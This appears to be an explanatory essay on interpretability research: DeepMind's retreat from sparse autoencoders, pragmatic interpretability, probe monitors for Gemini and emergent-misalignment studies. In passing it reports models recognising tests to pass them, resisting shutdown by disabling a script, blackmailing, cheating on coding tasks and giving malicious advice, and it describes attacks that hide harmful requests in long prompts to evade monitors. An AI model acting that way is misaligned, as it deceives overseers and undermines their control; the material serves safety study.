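Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a probe can learn: noise specific to the training examples, misleading cues that hold only for one kind of data, and the real signal, which holds everywhere. Both dense and sparse probes were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind as the training examples, so noise was not the problem. The sparse probes must have relied more on misleading cues than the dense ones did.

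The team suggests several reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case a sparse probe could fail even if the SAE had learned those concepts exactly. Alternatively, the combination may be simple, but the SAE may have distorted or missed some of the concepts, so that the probe had to approximate them with other latents. The dictionary may also represent misleading cues just as well as useful concepts. Nothing in a sparse probe's training favors a latent for violence over one for question marks if both separate the training data equally well.

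These explanations lead to different conclusions about SAEs. Better training might fix distorted or missing latents. If harmful intent is too complicated to express in a few of the model's concepts, better training would not help, and SAEs would be poorly suited to a task that developers care about. If the problem is misleading cues, a person could inspect the latents and exclude the bad ones. The team had already done something similar by cleaning the data, which also helped the dense probe. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these causes contributed, and they are much less sure than before that even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

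### What the team decided

The post's summary describes the decision as "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". The team would work less on understanding and improving SAEs but would still use them, particularly to investigate puzzling behaviour in models. It also planned to explore how a model changes between versions, how to interpret models deliberately trained to deceive, and how to interpret models that reason at length before answering. It would consider returning to SAE research if it found an important and tractable question, or if there was significant progress on SAEs' main faults.

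Smith and colleagues thought that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders and crosscoders (which learn a dictionary shared between several layers or models), were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon and might never do so. They thought the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense when it seemed that SAEs might transform everything else in interpretability. Since this now seemed less likely, they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. They stressed, however, that they did not think SAEs useless or want everyone to stop working on them.

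The DeepMind team found their own result disheartening but wrote that it alone would not have made them change direction. They also relied on negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and *AxBench* on steering, and on known faults of SAEs, such as absorption and low sensitivity (a latent often stays off on text that fits its description). They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where SAEs beat simpler methods.

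Members of the team had worked on two of the three outside studies, all but *AxBench*, so those studies are not entirely independent of the team. The team had built Gemma Scope and had little reason to want SAEs to fail. But its members may have had similar ideas about which tasks make a good test, and two of the negative results they relied on, including their own, came from probing.

Smith and colleagues dismissed most of the successes as niche or contrived. Their example was the system that Karvonen and colleagues had built to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a simple concept that should be easy for an SAE to capture. Sam Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had been much more impressed by that case. In a comment in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that, if the claims were true, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem from outside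 research, and a big milestone for interpretability. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a success. Marks cared that a company had the problem before anyone thought of SAEs, while Smith and colleagues wanted evidence that SAEs would also work for harder concepts. They did see some promise in using SAEs to remove concepts from image generators, audit models and suggest hypotheses about collections of text.

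The team recommended that people who continued with SAEs spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, the measure by which it had once promoted JumpReLU. It suggested they instead take a known fault, work out its cause, and check whether a change to training fixes it. Matryoshka SAEs were an encouraging example, because a fairly small change to the loss had substantially reduced absorption. The team also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute, or for other methods of grouping activations that give similar results. Anyone who no longer expects an SAE to find the model's true concepts may accept a somewhat worse one if it takes much less compute to train.

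### Work the team left unfinished

The post also contains a project of this kind, on latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and are often hard to interpret. Under the usual JumpReLU penalty, a latent that fires on 10 percent of tokens costs as much as ten latents that fire on 1 percent each, so training has no reason to avoid it. Smith and colleagues added a term that makes frequent latents more expensive. If ω_i is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, the new penalty is

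λ · (sum over all latents of ω_i · (1 + ω_i/ω_0))

where ω_0 sets the frequency at which the extra cost becomes important. With ω_0 at 0.1, and leaving λ aside, ten latents that fire on 1 percent of tokens cost 0.11 together, while a single latent that fires on 10 percent costs 0.20. A latent that fires on half of all tokens costs 3.0, six times as much as before. The change removed nearly all of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

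To judge whether this made the SAE easier to interpret, the team also changed how it averaged auto-interpretation scores. The usual average counts every latent equally, so an SAE could score well even if most of its latents represented particular pairs of words and it relied mainly on a few incomprehensible latents that fire all the time. The team therefore weighted each latent's score by how often the latent fires. On this measure, the new penalty tended to do better than the standard one.

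A reader objected that frequent latents might represent something real and that the penalty might only split them into rarer latents. The team had raised the same possibility in the post and had not tested the new SAEs on probing or steering. One member replied that they would probably have checked the idea further if they were continuing with SAE work, but thought releasing it was better than holding it back.

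### Whether a perfect SAE would have passed the test

The announcement led to a debate on X, and Marks copied part of it into the comments under the post. Nanda explained there that researchers had hoped SAEs would find things nobody was looking for, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. He said that the experiment did not test the first of these hopes, but that a complete and crisp breakdown into interpretable concepts should have done better on it.

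Marks, who by then worked at Anthropic, disagreed. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down into understandable latents with nothing missing, sparse probes might not generalize much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. In his view, this claim had been worth testing but was not really about SAEs.

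A made-up example supports him. Suppose a perfect SAE has 40 latents for different signs of harmful intent, such as interest in a weapon, a wish for secrecy or anger at a particular person. Their directions are all at right angles. Harmless prompts activate none of the 40, and each harmful prompt in the training data activates ten at random, each with strength 1. The harmful prompts in the OOD set are better disguised and activate only two. A sparse probe detects a harmful prompt if at least one of the latents it uses fires. Otherwise it gives the prompt the same score as a harmless one and can only guess between them.

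A probe with 20 latents misses a familiar harmful prompt only if all ten of its signs are among the 20 latents left out, which happens for about 2 in 10,000 such prompts. It misses a disguised prompt if both signs are among those left out, which has a probability of (20/40) × (19/39), or 24 percent. The AUROC is 1 minus half the share of harmful prompts missed.

| Probe | AUROC, familiar prompts | AUROC, disguised prompts |
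|---|---|---|
| 1 latent | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| 5 latents | 0.892 | 0.619 |
| 20 latents | 0.9999 | 0.878 |
| Dense probe | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The dense probe can use the sum of all 40 directions, which gives every disguised harmful prompt a score of 2 and every harmless prompt a score of 0. Although nothing is wrong with the SAE, the results follow the same pattern as DeepMind's. A single latent cannot fit the familiar data, 20 latents fit it almost perfectly but transfer worse, and the dense probe both fits the familiar data and transfers well. Marks is therefore right that this pattern is not evidence of an SAE failing to find the model's concepts.

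In the example, the dense probe works on disguised prompts because all 40 signs also occur in the training data. If the disguised prompts contained only new signs, at right angles to the old ones, the probe would give them all a score of zero and do no better than guessing. DeepMind's OOD result of 0.999 therefore means that one direction learned from some collections of prompts also separates harmful from harmless prompts in others. That direction could be a sum of many concepts, as in the example. It could also be a general concept of harmful intent that the model has but the SAE failed to learn as a latent. Absorption might cause this, if latents for particular kinds of harm each took over part of the general direction. Smith and colleagues mention both a mix of concepts and a badly learned one, but their probing scores don't distinguish between the two.

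The probes on reconstructions are better evidence of a fault in the SAEs. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, so probes on its reconstructions would lose nothing, but the probes on real reconstructions lost 0.048 and 0.039 on OOD data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also suggests that real SAEs are far from perfect. It tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features, and three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining about 71 percent of the variation. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct fairly well and still miss most of the features.

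Nanda replied to Marks that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, then SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with results slightly below those of a dense probe. He took a large gap to mean that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the SAEs were bad or because harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts. His argument supports using the probe for monitoring, since a developer can make that choice without knowing why the SAE did worse. It does not establish his earlier claim that the experiment tested how crisp or complete the dictionary was. He also said that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the result.

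Another commenter thought the test unfair because it began with a human concept and then looked for it inside the model. The model's own concept of harmful intent might be slightly different, matching the human labels 98 percent of the time. An SAE that found the model's concept would then score worse, even though that concept would better predict what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. That would better test whether latents match the model's concepts. DeepMind's labels, which deliberately ignored whether the model refused, are better suited to a monitor that must catch harmful requests even when the model has been fooled.

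### SAEs or interpretability in general

Nanda replied that more than this one experiment had changed his mind. He said that several attempts at practical tasks had failed, researchers had found many faults in SAEs, and the few successes seemed contrived or concerned discovery. Marks accepted much of this evidence but thought some of it counted against interpretability as a whole, not just SAEs.

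Marks wrote that people should think less of SAEs when an SAE reconstructs activations badly or its latents are hard to make sense of. If a simple method unrelated to interpretability beats an SAE, he wrote, they should conclude that the task needed less interpretability than they had thought. In one of his examples, the gender experiment, deleting gendered words had worked about as well as his own method, SHIFT. In another, teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using SAEs.

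He put linear probes in the same group. A probe uses a model's activations, but someone who uses it only to sort prompts, without studying the direction it has learned, doesn't come to understand the model any better. On this view, the harmful-intent experiment showed that developers can build a good monitor without understanding how the model represents harm, which is good for safety but reduces the need for interpretability.

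Conmy said he had lowered his expectations for interpretability more broadly. Since the early experiments for the project, he had done little mechanistic interpretability and had moved to other work on model internals and evaluations. He still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort the field had put into them, and he extended this view to cross-layer transcoders, a new relative of SAEs on which researchers had published results that day. He found that work exciting but thought many uncertainties had to be resolved before such methods could improve safety much beyond what would happen without them.

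Marks said that a fair probing test of SAEs would let a person inspect the latents and decide which ones a probe may use, as SHIFT had done. DeepMind chose the latents for its sparse probes by their statistics alone, without using people's ability to read a latent's description. In the made-up example, a person could recognize and include all 40 signs, even if the training data had made only 20 seem necessary. The team had used human judgement to clean the data but did not report a test in which people chose the latents.

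### Discovery, and concepts nobody can label

Tom McGrath, chief scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire, defended SAEs on different grounds. He preferred the term "interpreter models" because he cared about the goal of interpreting a model, not the details of the method. He was excited about them because they learn without labels, which he called the only way to learn something new. The harmful-intent experiment tested a concept the team had chosen in advance, so it does not contradict McGrath. Nanda agreed that finding unexpected things remained promising.

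But McGrath's argument leaves open whether SAEs are the best way to make discoveries. Rajamanoharan compared them with clustering, an older family of methods that sort data into groups without labels. He wrote that these methods can give a useful first impression but often divide the data in awkward ways, and that once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably do better. He did not know whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that only look at a model's inputs and outputs, or that need no compute-intensive training beforehand. Simple methods answer many questions about today's models well enough, but he thought this might change, so he still considered interpretability worth pursuing. DeepMind's question-mark latent pointed the team to a flaw that they might otherwise have missed, but reading the prompts or checking an ordinary probe could also have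 revealed it.

Marks agreed with most of this and said he had always thought of SAEs as a kind of clustering loosely linked to the model's internal mechanisms. He conceded that people who had seen SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, the hope of listing every feature in a model, had good reason to be disappointed. He had never thought interpretability needed to be complete to be valuable. He argued that if it was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. DeepMind's experiment rested on similar reasoning, although Marks would have chosen a different task.

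He estimated that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35 percent of the value of interpretability. He thought most of the value lies in checking how a model reaches its answers when no available data separates good reasoning from bad. He had described this problem in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (2024). Two classifiers give the same answer on every example a developer can check, but one uses the intended reasoning and the other uses a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. The developer has no labelled examples on which they differ, so cannot train a probe in the ordinary way to distinguish them, and can only look for differences in what happens inside them.

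SHIFT solves a simple version of this problem. A person could not tell from the biased biographies whether the classifier had learned profession or gender, but could tell by inspecting the latents it relied on. Marks acknowledged that the success of deleting words had made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder cases. He still thought it addressed a problem that almost no other method had a chance of solving.

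Rohin Shah, a co-author of the DeepMind post, asked in a comment whether Marks expected the problem to arise in practice. Shah doubted it would come up much if people put a lot of effort into creating the missing data. He thought this condition was fair because they would presumably put a lot of effort into interpretability too. His point is strong for the gender experiment, because anyone can collect biographies of female professors and male nurses, and a probe trained on such balanced data did about as well as SHIFT with retraining.

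It has less force for one of the cases that worry Marks most, in which a model may report either what it believes or what it expects people to believe. If the model knows more than the people who label its answers, they cannot reliably label the questions on which those two reports would differ. But Marks did not claim that SHIFT would work in this case. In his 2024 post, he expected the decisive step, in which a person judges the latents, to fail completely, because a latent for what is true and a latent for what clever people think is true would fire on much the same texts. He hoped to tell such latents apart by studying how they interact with others inside the model, which would require better interpretation methods than researchers had.

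## DeepMind's new programme and its second release, 2025 to 2026

After the March 2025 decision, DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved towards problems that other safety teams already had. In a job advertisement, Google DeepMind described a new applied interpretability subteam that would use models' internals to make the models safer in production. Nanda had also become less hopeful about the field. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead" because he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

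The Google DeepMind team published its own account, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, on 1 December 2025. In it, Nanda and his colleagues write that they have stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, and they invite researchers who share their goals to do the same. They call their new approach pragmatic interpretability. Joshua Engels, who had led the MIT probing study with Kantamneni before joining DeepMind, was a co-author.

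### Starting from a problem

The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to turn out well for humanity. Nobody can measure progress towards that directly, so each project needs two kinds of nearer goal. The first, called a North Star, is an intermediate goal that would clearly help, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognize a test. The second, called a proxy task, is a goal researchers can measure on a current model, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it.

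The Google DeepMind team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would be convincing evidence of progress toward the North Star. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. Once researchers have a task, the team advises them to try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop something more complicated only if those fail, an approach it calls method minimalism.

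Its main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

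SAEs did no better than this vector, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for simple methods.

Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in real use could be higher or lower than 8 percent. It could be higher because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of the test. It could be lower because the vector may contain concepts connected with misbehaviour, in which case steering caused some of the misbehaviour recorded in the test. The DeepMind team thinks this second possibility is unlikely here.

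The team investigated one case by reading a model's written reasoning, without studying its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve mathematics problems in a computer terminal and was warned that it would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When the researchers added that shutdown takes absolute precedence, the model always complied. The research organization Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every model's behaviour.

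Projects can also start from curiosity. The team gives these about two weeks, after which the researchers must look for a proxy task to confirm what they have found. As an example, the team cites the study by Ferrando and colleagues, who came across latents for known and unknown names while exploring hallucinations and then confirmed the finding by steering.

### The team's verdict on its SAE research

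The team's earlier work on SAEs did poorly by this standard. The Google DeepMind researchers had spent much of 2024 on it and now thought they had made "significant tactical errors". They had measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity, and they believed they would have advanced much faster by measuring performance on proxy tasks. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success but was never realistic, and nobody knew how a smaller improvement, such as JumpReLU's slight advantage over TopK, affected what an SAE could do.

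The team had hoped that SAEs would give an interpretable description of any activation. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned that SAEs could scale to the largest models without breaking, but little about whether that hope was realistic. The team also sees no sign that the remaining reconstruction error will go away. Larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, which suggests that the error is more than interference.

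The team learned far more from comparisons with simpler methods. It concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering unexpected things, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for should build a dataset instead. It noted one partial exception, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers of personal information, though not on English-only data.

The team could have learned some of this earlier, without better models or better SAEs. In 2024, Nanda's list of open problems for Gemma Scope already included comparisons with fair baselines. The experiment on harmful requests used Gemma 2 9B, which was available when Gemma Scope came out, and Farrell and colleagues ran their unlearning tests in 2024. Newer models do make better test subjects for some other questions, since behaviours such as awareness of being tested were barely visible in models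 before 2025.

The team is still interested in SAE research with a practical aim, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming against its developers. In a companion post, Google DeepMind lists SAEs among the methods for suggesting explanations for a model's behaviour and for finding patterns in large collections of text. In one example, researchers ran open models on answers from several leading chatbots, applied SAEs to the activations, and found that xAI's Grok 4 was unusually cautious.

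### Advice from inside a large company

DeepMind's researchers have frontier models, training data and a lot of compute. They say they mostly left these advantages out of their argument, and they believe the approach also suits people outside AI companies, who may benefit most from methods that need little compute. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability.

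Some of the recommended work depends on access. The Google DeepMind team does not expect findings from toy models or GPT-2 Small to matter, because these models differ too much from frontier models. It attributes part of the success of Lindsey's team to early access to new models and to private records of their training. An outsider can study an open model's written reasoning, but could not have steered Claude Sonnet 4.5.

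The team also denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google. It says it has a lot of autonomy, and that Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, all outside the large AI companies, had argued for a broadly similar approach. Their agreement shows that people can reach this position without working for Google, but it is weaker evidence of what influenced the team, whose probes did end up in a Google product.

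### Objections to the approach

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected in the comments that planning research around its impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, he argued, could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had their theories. He asked readers to imagine them considering only plans that would work within ten years.

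The team had partly conceded this. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs but agree some people should do it. They expect the field to do too much of it, because it is the work many researchers enjoy most. They find it hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering in particular.

Lindsey's work, the leading example of pragmatic interpretability, gives Ngo some support because it began with the kind of exploration he defends. Lindsey's team steered Sonnet 4.5 towards thinking that it was in real use, to see what would happen, and found that it blackmailed people more often. In another project, on what makes a model act as an assistant, the researchers experimented for a month or two without a clear goal. The Google DeepMind team concedes that this project might have failed if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning.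 But it replies that Lindsey's team has unusual access and judgement, and that most people should set themselves stricter limits.

Ngo also criticized AI safety research more generally, though he said pragmatic interpretability was not his main target. He distinguished scientific work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, from engineering work that makes models somewhat safer and from work that mainly influences politics. He thought ambitious interpretability had been an attempt at science. He considered pragmatic interpretability nominally engineering, but feared that in practice it would mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

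Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thought that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, and he pointed out that what Ngo called "engineering" includes much of what people normally call science. The two did not settle whether such work reduces risk overall. Shah expected it to do so substantially on average, though any particular project might backfire, while Ngo doubted that incremental work reliably improves anything.

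Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing course openly but thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, and he blamed its long dominance on the community's excessive reverence for Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who led much of the early research. The team acknowledges that others saw the problems first, and it thanks Shah for being right about many of them "well before we were". But Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings and their latent for Arabic script also gave researchers reasons to try SAEs, whoever had proposed the idea.

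Another critic called pragmatic interpretability a trap because it judges people who take on the extra work of studying a model's internals against people who use whatever works. Only projects that beat simple methods would survive, and people would eventually stop asking whether a project had explained anything about the model. The critic's example was a method that trains one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers concede that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that a description may include things the activation does not contain. The descriptions may therefore neither explain the model nor be a reliable way to monitor it.

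The team partly answers this objection in its post. A proxy task can test understanding directly, as when one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another group tries to find it. Researchers can also use an explanation to predict what a particular change to a prompt will do. When a study is meant to build understanding, the team cares more about such predictions than about beating other methods. The objection does apply to the Sonnet work, which repaired a measurement without explaining much about the model. The team agrees and classifies that work as a use of model internals rather than as interpretability.

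### Probes for monitoring Gemini

The experiment on harmful requests had suggested that companies could already monitor their models with linear probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe what it took to detect requests for help with cyberattacks this way. They tested their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. Checking every prompt with a second language model of similar capability could double running costs, whereas a probe adds very little because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway.

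Very long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a short harmful request in a large amount of harmless code. An ordinary linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 899,900 tokens of code score −1 each. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone, so the probe misses the request.

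Using the highest score would catch it but also cause false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 harmless tokens causes a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 causes one 59 percent of the time.

Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise. Their chosen probe passes each activation through a small neural network and computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens:

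window score = (sum of α_j · v_j) / (sum of α_j)

Here v_j is the score of token j, and α_j is a weight that the probe calculates from the token's activation. The probe then uses the highest window score in the prompt. A harmful sentence can fill a whole window, so the rest of the prompt does not dilute its score. A single odd token also has less effect than it would if the probe used the highest token score.

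| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly written jailbreaks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe (weighted average of the whole prompt) | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
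| Chosen probe (highest ten-token window) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error also covers other kinds of prompts and counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The simplest linear probe missed 99 percent of the attacks in long prompts, so the near-perfect score in the earlier experiment, which used mostly short prompts, was a poor guide to performance on long ones. The probes in the table had been trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced the overall error to 2.38 percent, but cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

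Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of their probe outperforms every language model they tried. Their results do not support this, because the variant has an overall error of 2.50 percent, compared with 2.04 for Flash and 2.21 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results do support their more modest claim that the best probes perform comparably to the language models at a tiny fraction of the cost, which they put at less than a ten-thousandth.

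The two methods can be combined by using the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sending uncertain cases to Flash. With about 8 percent of prompts sent to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either method alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a combination that beats Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, but they warn that the uncertainty is large and that most of the differences lie within it.

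Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. In the last test, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each harmful request in a story, and the chosen probe missed 42 percent of the rewritten requests. The paper's main comparison does not include SAE probes, so it adds no evidence that SAEs do worse, but it does show what the team chose to develop to protect a product.

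### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after explaining why it no longer prioritised SAE research, the team released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger suite than the first. Google DeepMind says on its website that making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first suite needed, and training more than a trillion parameters. To the company's knowledge, no AI lab had released a larger set of open interpretability tools.

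The suite covers ten Gemma 3 models, the base and chat versions of all five sizes (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters).

| Tool | Models | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output | All ten | Every layer |
| Transcoders, with and without a skip connection | All ten | Every layer |
| Crosscoders | All ten | Four layers together |
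| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B, base and chat | All layers together |

At every layer, the SAEs and transcoders come in widths of 16K and 262K latents. The team also trained residual-stream SAEs with up to a million latents at four depths in each model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 262K latents, with 30 to 60 active per token, to most people who want to find latents for a particular behaviour.

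For the chat SAEs, the team followed the advice Smith and colleagues had drawn from their probing experiment. It took real user prompts, had each Gemma model answer them, and finetuned the base-model SAEs on the resulting conversations.

Most of the other additions are for tracing computations. An MLP layer is partly linear, meaning that part of its output is just a fixed matrix times its input. A skip connection handles this part separately:

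output = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The latents f(x) then only have to account for what the matrix W_skip cannot. In the technical paper, Google DeepMind reports that skip connections made the transcoders more accurate at the same sparsity.

A model may also spread a single feature over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of it. The suite's crosscoders use dictionaries shared across layers and are meant to capture the whole feature. Each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones, so it cannot use information from a later layer to explain an earlier one. Cross-layer transcoders do something similar for MLP computations. In a test on one prompt, the team needed fewer latents to explain the 1B model's prediction with cross-layer transcoders than with single-layer ones.

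The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. If latents at each layer can write to that layer and every later one, the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B require 351 sets of output weights, and the 62 layers of the 27B model would require 1,953. This is probably why the team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

### Two changes to the training

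The team trained the SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, named after Russian nesting dolls, to reduce feature absorption. The latents have a fixed order. The first group of them has to reconstruct the activation alone, and so does each larger group that contains it, up to the whole dictionary:

loss = ‖x − x̂_1‖² + ‖x − x̂_2‖² + ... + sparsity penalty

Here x̂_1 is the reconstruction from the smallest group, x̂_2 the one from the next, and so on. The smallest group tends to fill up with general latents, because these help on the most tokens.

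The earlier example of words that begin with S shows why this discourages absorption. The activation on "short" is f1 + f2, where f1 is the direction for the first letter and f2 the direction for the word. Suppose the smallest group includes the latent for S but not the one for "short". If the S latent fires, the group returns f1 and its squared error is 1. If the latent for "short" has absorbed the first letter, the S latent stays off, the group returns nothing, and its squared error is 2. With a penalty of λ for each active latent, absorption still reduces the penalty by λ, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error. Absorption therefore lowers the total loss only if λ is greater than 1, whereas in an ordinary SAE it always does.

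DeepMind's website makes a stronger claim for this technique than its researchers do. According to the website, Matryoshka training "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". In their announcement, the researchers say only that others have found it to reduce absorption. The technical paper's evaluations do not measure absorption in the new SAEs, and the team lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

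The other change is a new version of the frequency penalty that the team had tried in March 2025 against latents that fire very often. Instead of building it into the sparsity penalty, the team added it separately and controlled the overall sparsity with another term:

λ · (2/L) · (L0 − L)²

L is the target number of active latents. With a target of 50, the penalty is zero at an L0 of 50, 4λ at 60 and 100λ at 100. The team could therefore choose the sparsity directly.

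With a strong frequency penalty, no latent fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. In an automated test on the 1B model, frequent latents were slightly less interpretable than rare ones, so removing them may help a little. The team did not report whether the penalty had only split frequent latents into rarer ones, a possibility a reader had raised in March.

### Releasing SAEs after deprioritizing them

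In its announcement, the team addressed the apparent contradiction by writing that Google DeepMind had deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs but still hoped they would be useful to the community. The technical paper makes the same distinction between studying SAEs and using them. The team is interested in tracing large circuits and in practical tasks such as debugging strange behaviour, but "less excited" about new SAE designs. It also says it was encouraged by the research others had done with the first suite.

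This is consistent with method minimalism, because how simple a method is depends partly on what already exists. A researcher who would have to train an SAE before starting a project should probably try a probe first, but if they can download the SAE and look up its latents on Neuronpedia, it may be the quickest way to get ideas. In their December post, the DeepMind researchers make the same point about cross-layer transcoders, which they think should be a standard tool for anyone who already has them.

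The team's evaluation of the new suite is harder to reconcile with its change of mind. In its post, the team had criticized measuring progress by reconstruction and sparsity, yet the technical paper mainly reports these measures, along with how often latents fire and how interpretable they are. Google DeepMind did not compare the new SAEs with probes or steering vectors on any practical task. As in 2024, it listed such comparisons as open problems for the suite's users.

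## SAE research outside DeepMind after the announcement, 2025 to 2026

While DeepMind's team built probes for Gemini, researchers elsewhere kept using SAEs, often for problems where they did not know in advance what to look for. Others asked whether the field's benchmarks can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones, and whether two training runs produce the same latents.

Anthropic had turned the first kind of problem into an "auditing game" in which teams had to find an objective hidden in a model during training. The alternative Marks had mentioned, searching the training data by meaning, requires access to that data, which many developers do not publish even when they publish the model's weights. An auditor of such a model can still use an SAE.

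### The cause of emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used an SAE to investigate why finetuning a model on a narrow fault, such as code with security holes, can make it malicious in general. Researchers had discovered this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, by accident. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

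The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran 44 prompts that can draw out malicious answers through the model before and after finetuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They steered with each of the top 1,000, looking for latents that made the original model misbehave when added and made the finetuned models behave when subtracted. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10 percent of answers became incoherent. Ten latents had the strongest effects.

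The most powerful of the ten latents fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The OpenAI researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice. These results suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Finetuning on wrong answers would then strengthen a character who gives bad advice, along with its other habits, because that character makes the wrong answers more likely.

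The OpenAI researchers found this without having to think of a persona beforehand. Subtracting the average activation before finetuning from the average afterwards would also have given a direction, and it might have steered the model just as well, but it would not have come with a collection of texts that show what it represents. The researchers say, from experience rather than a measured comparison, that they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions.

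The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. When the team mixed right and wrong answers in the finetuning data, the latent was already much more active with 5 percent wrong answers, while the team's evaluation detected misalignment only at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test.

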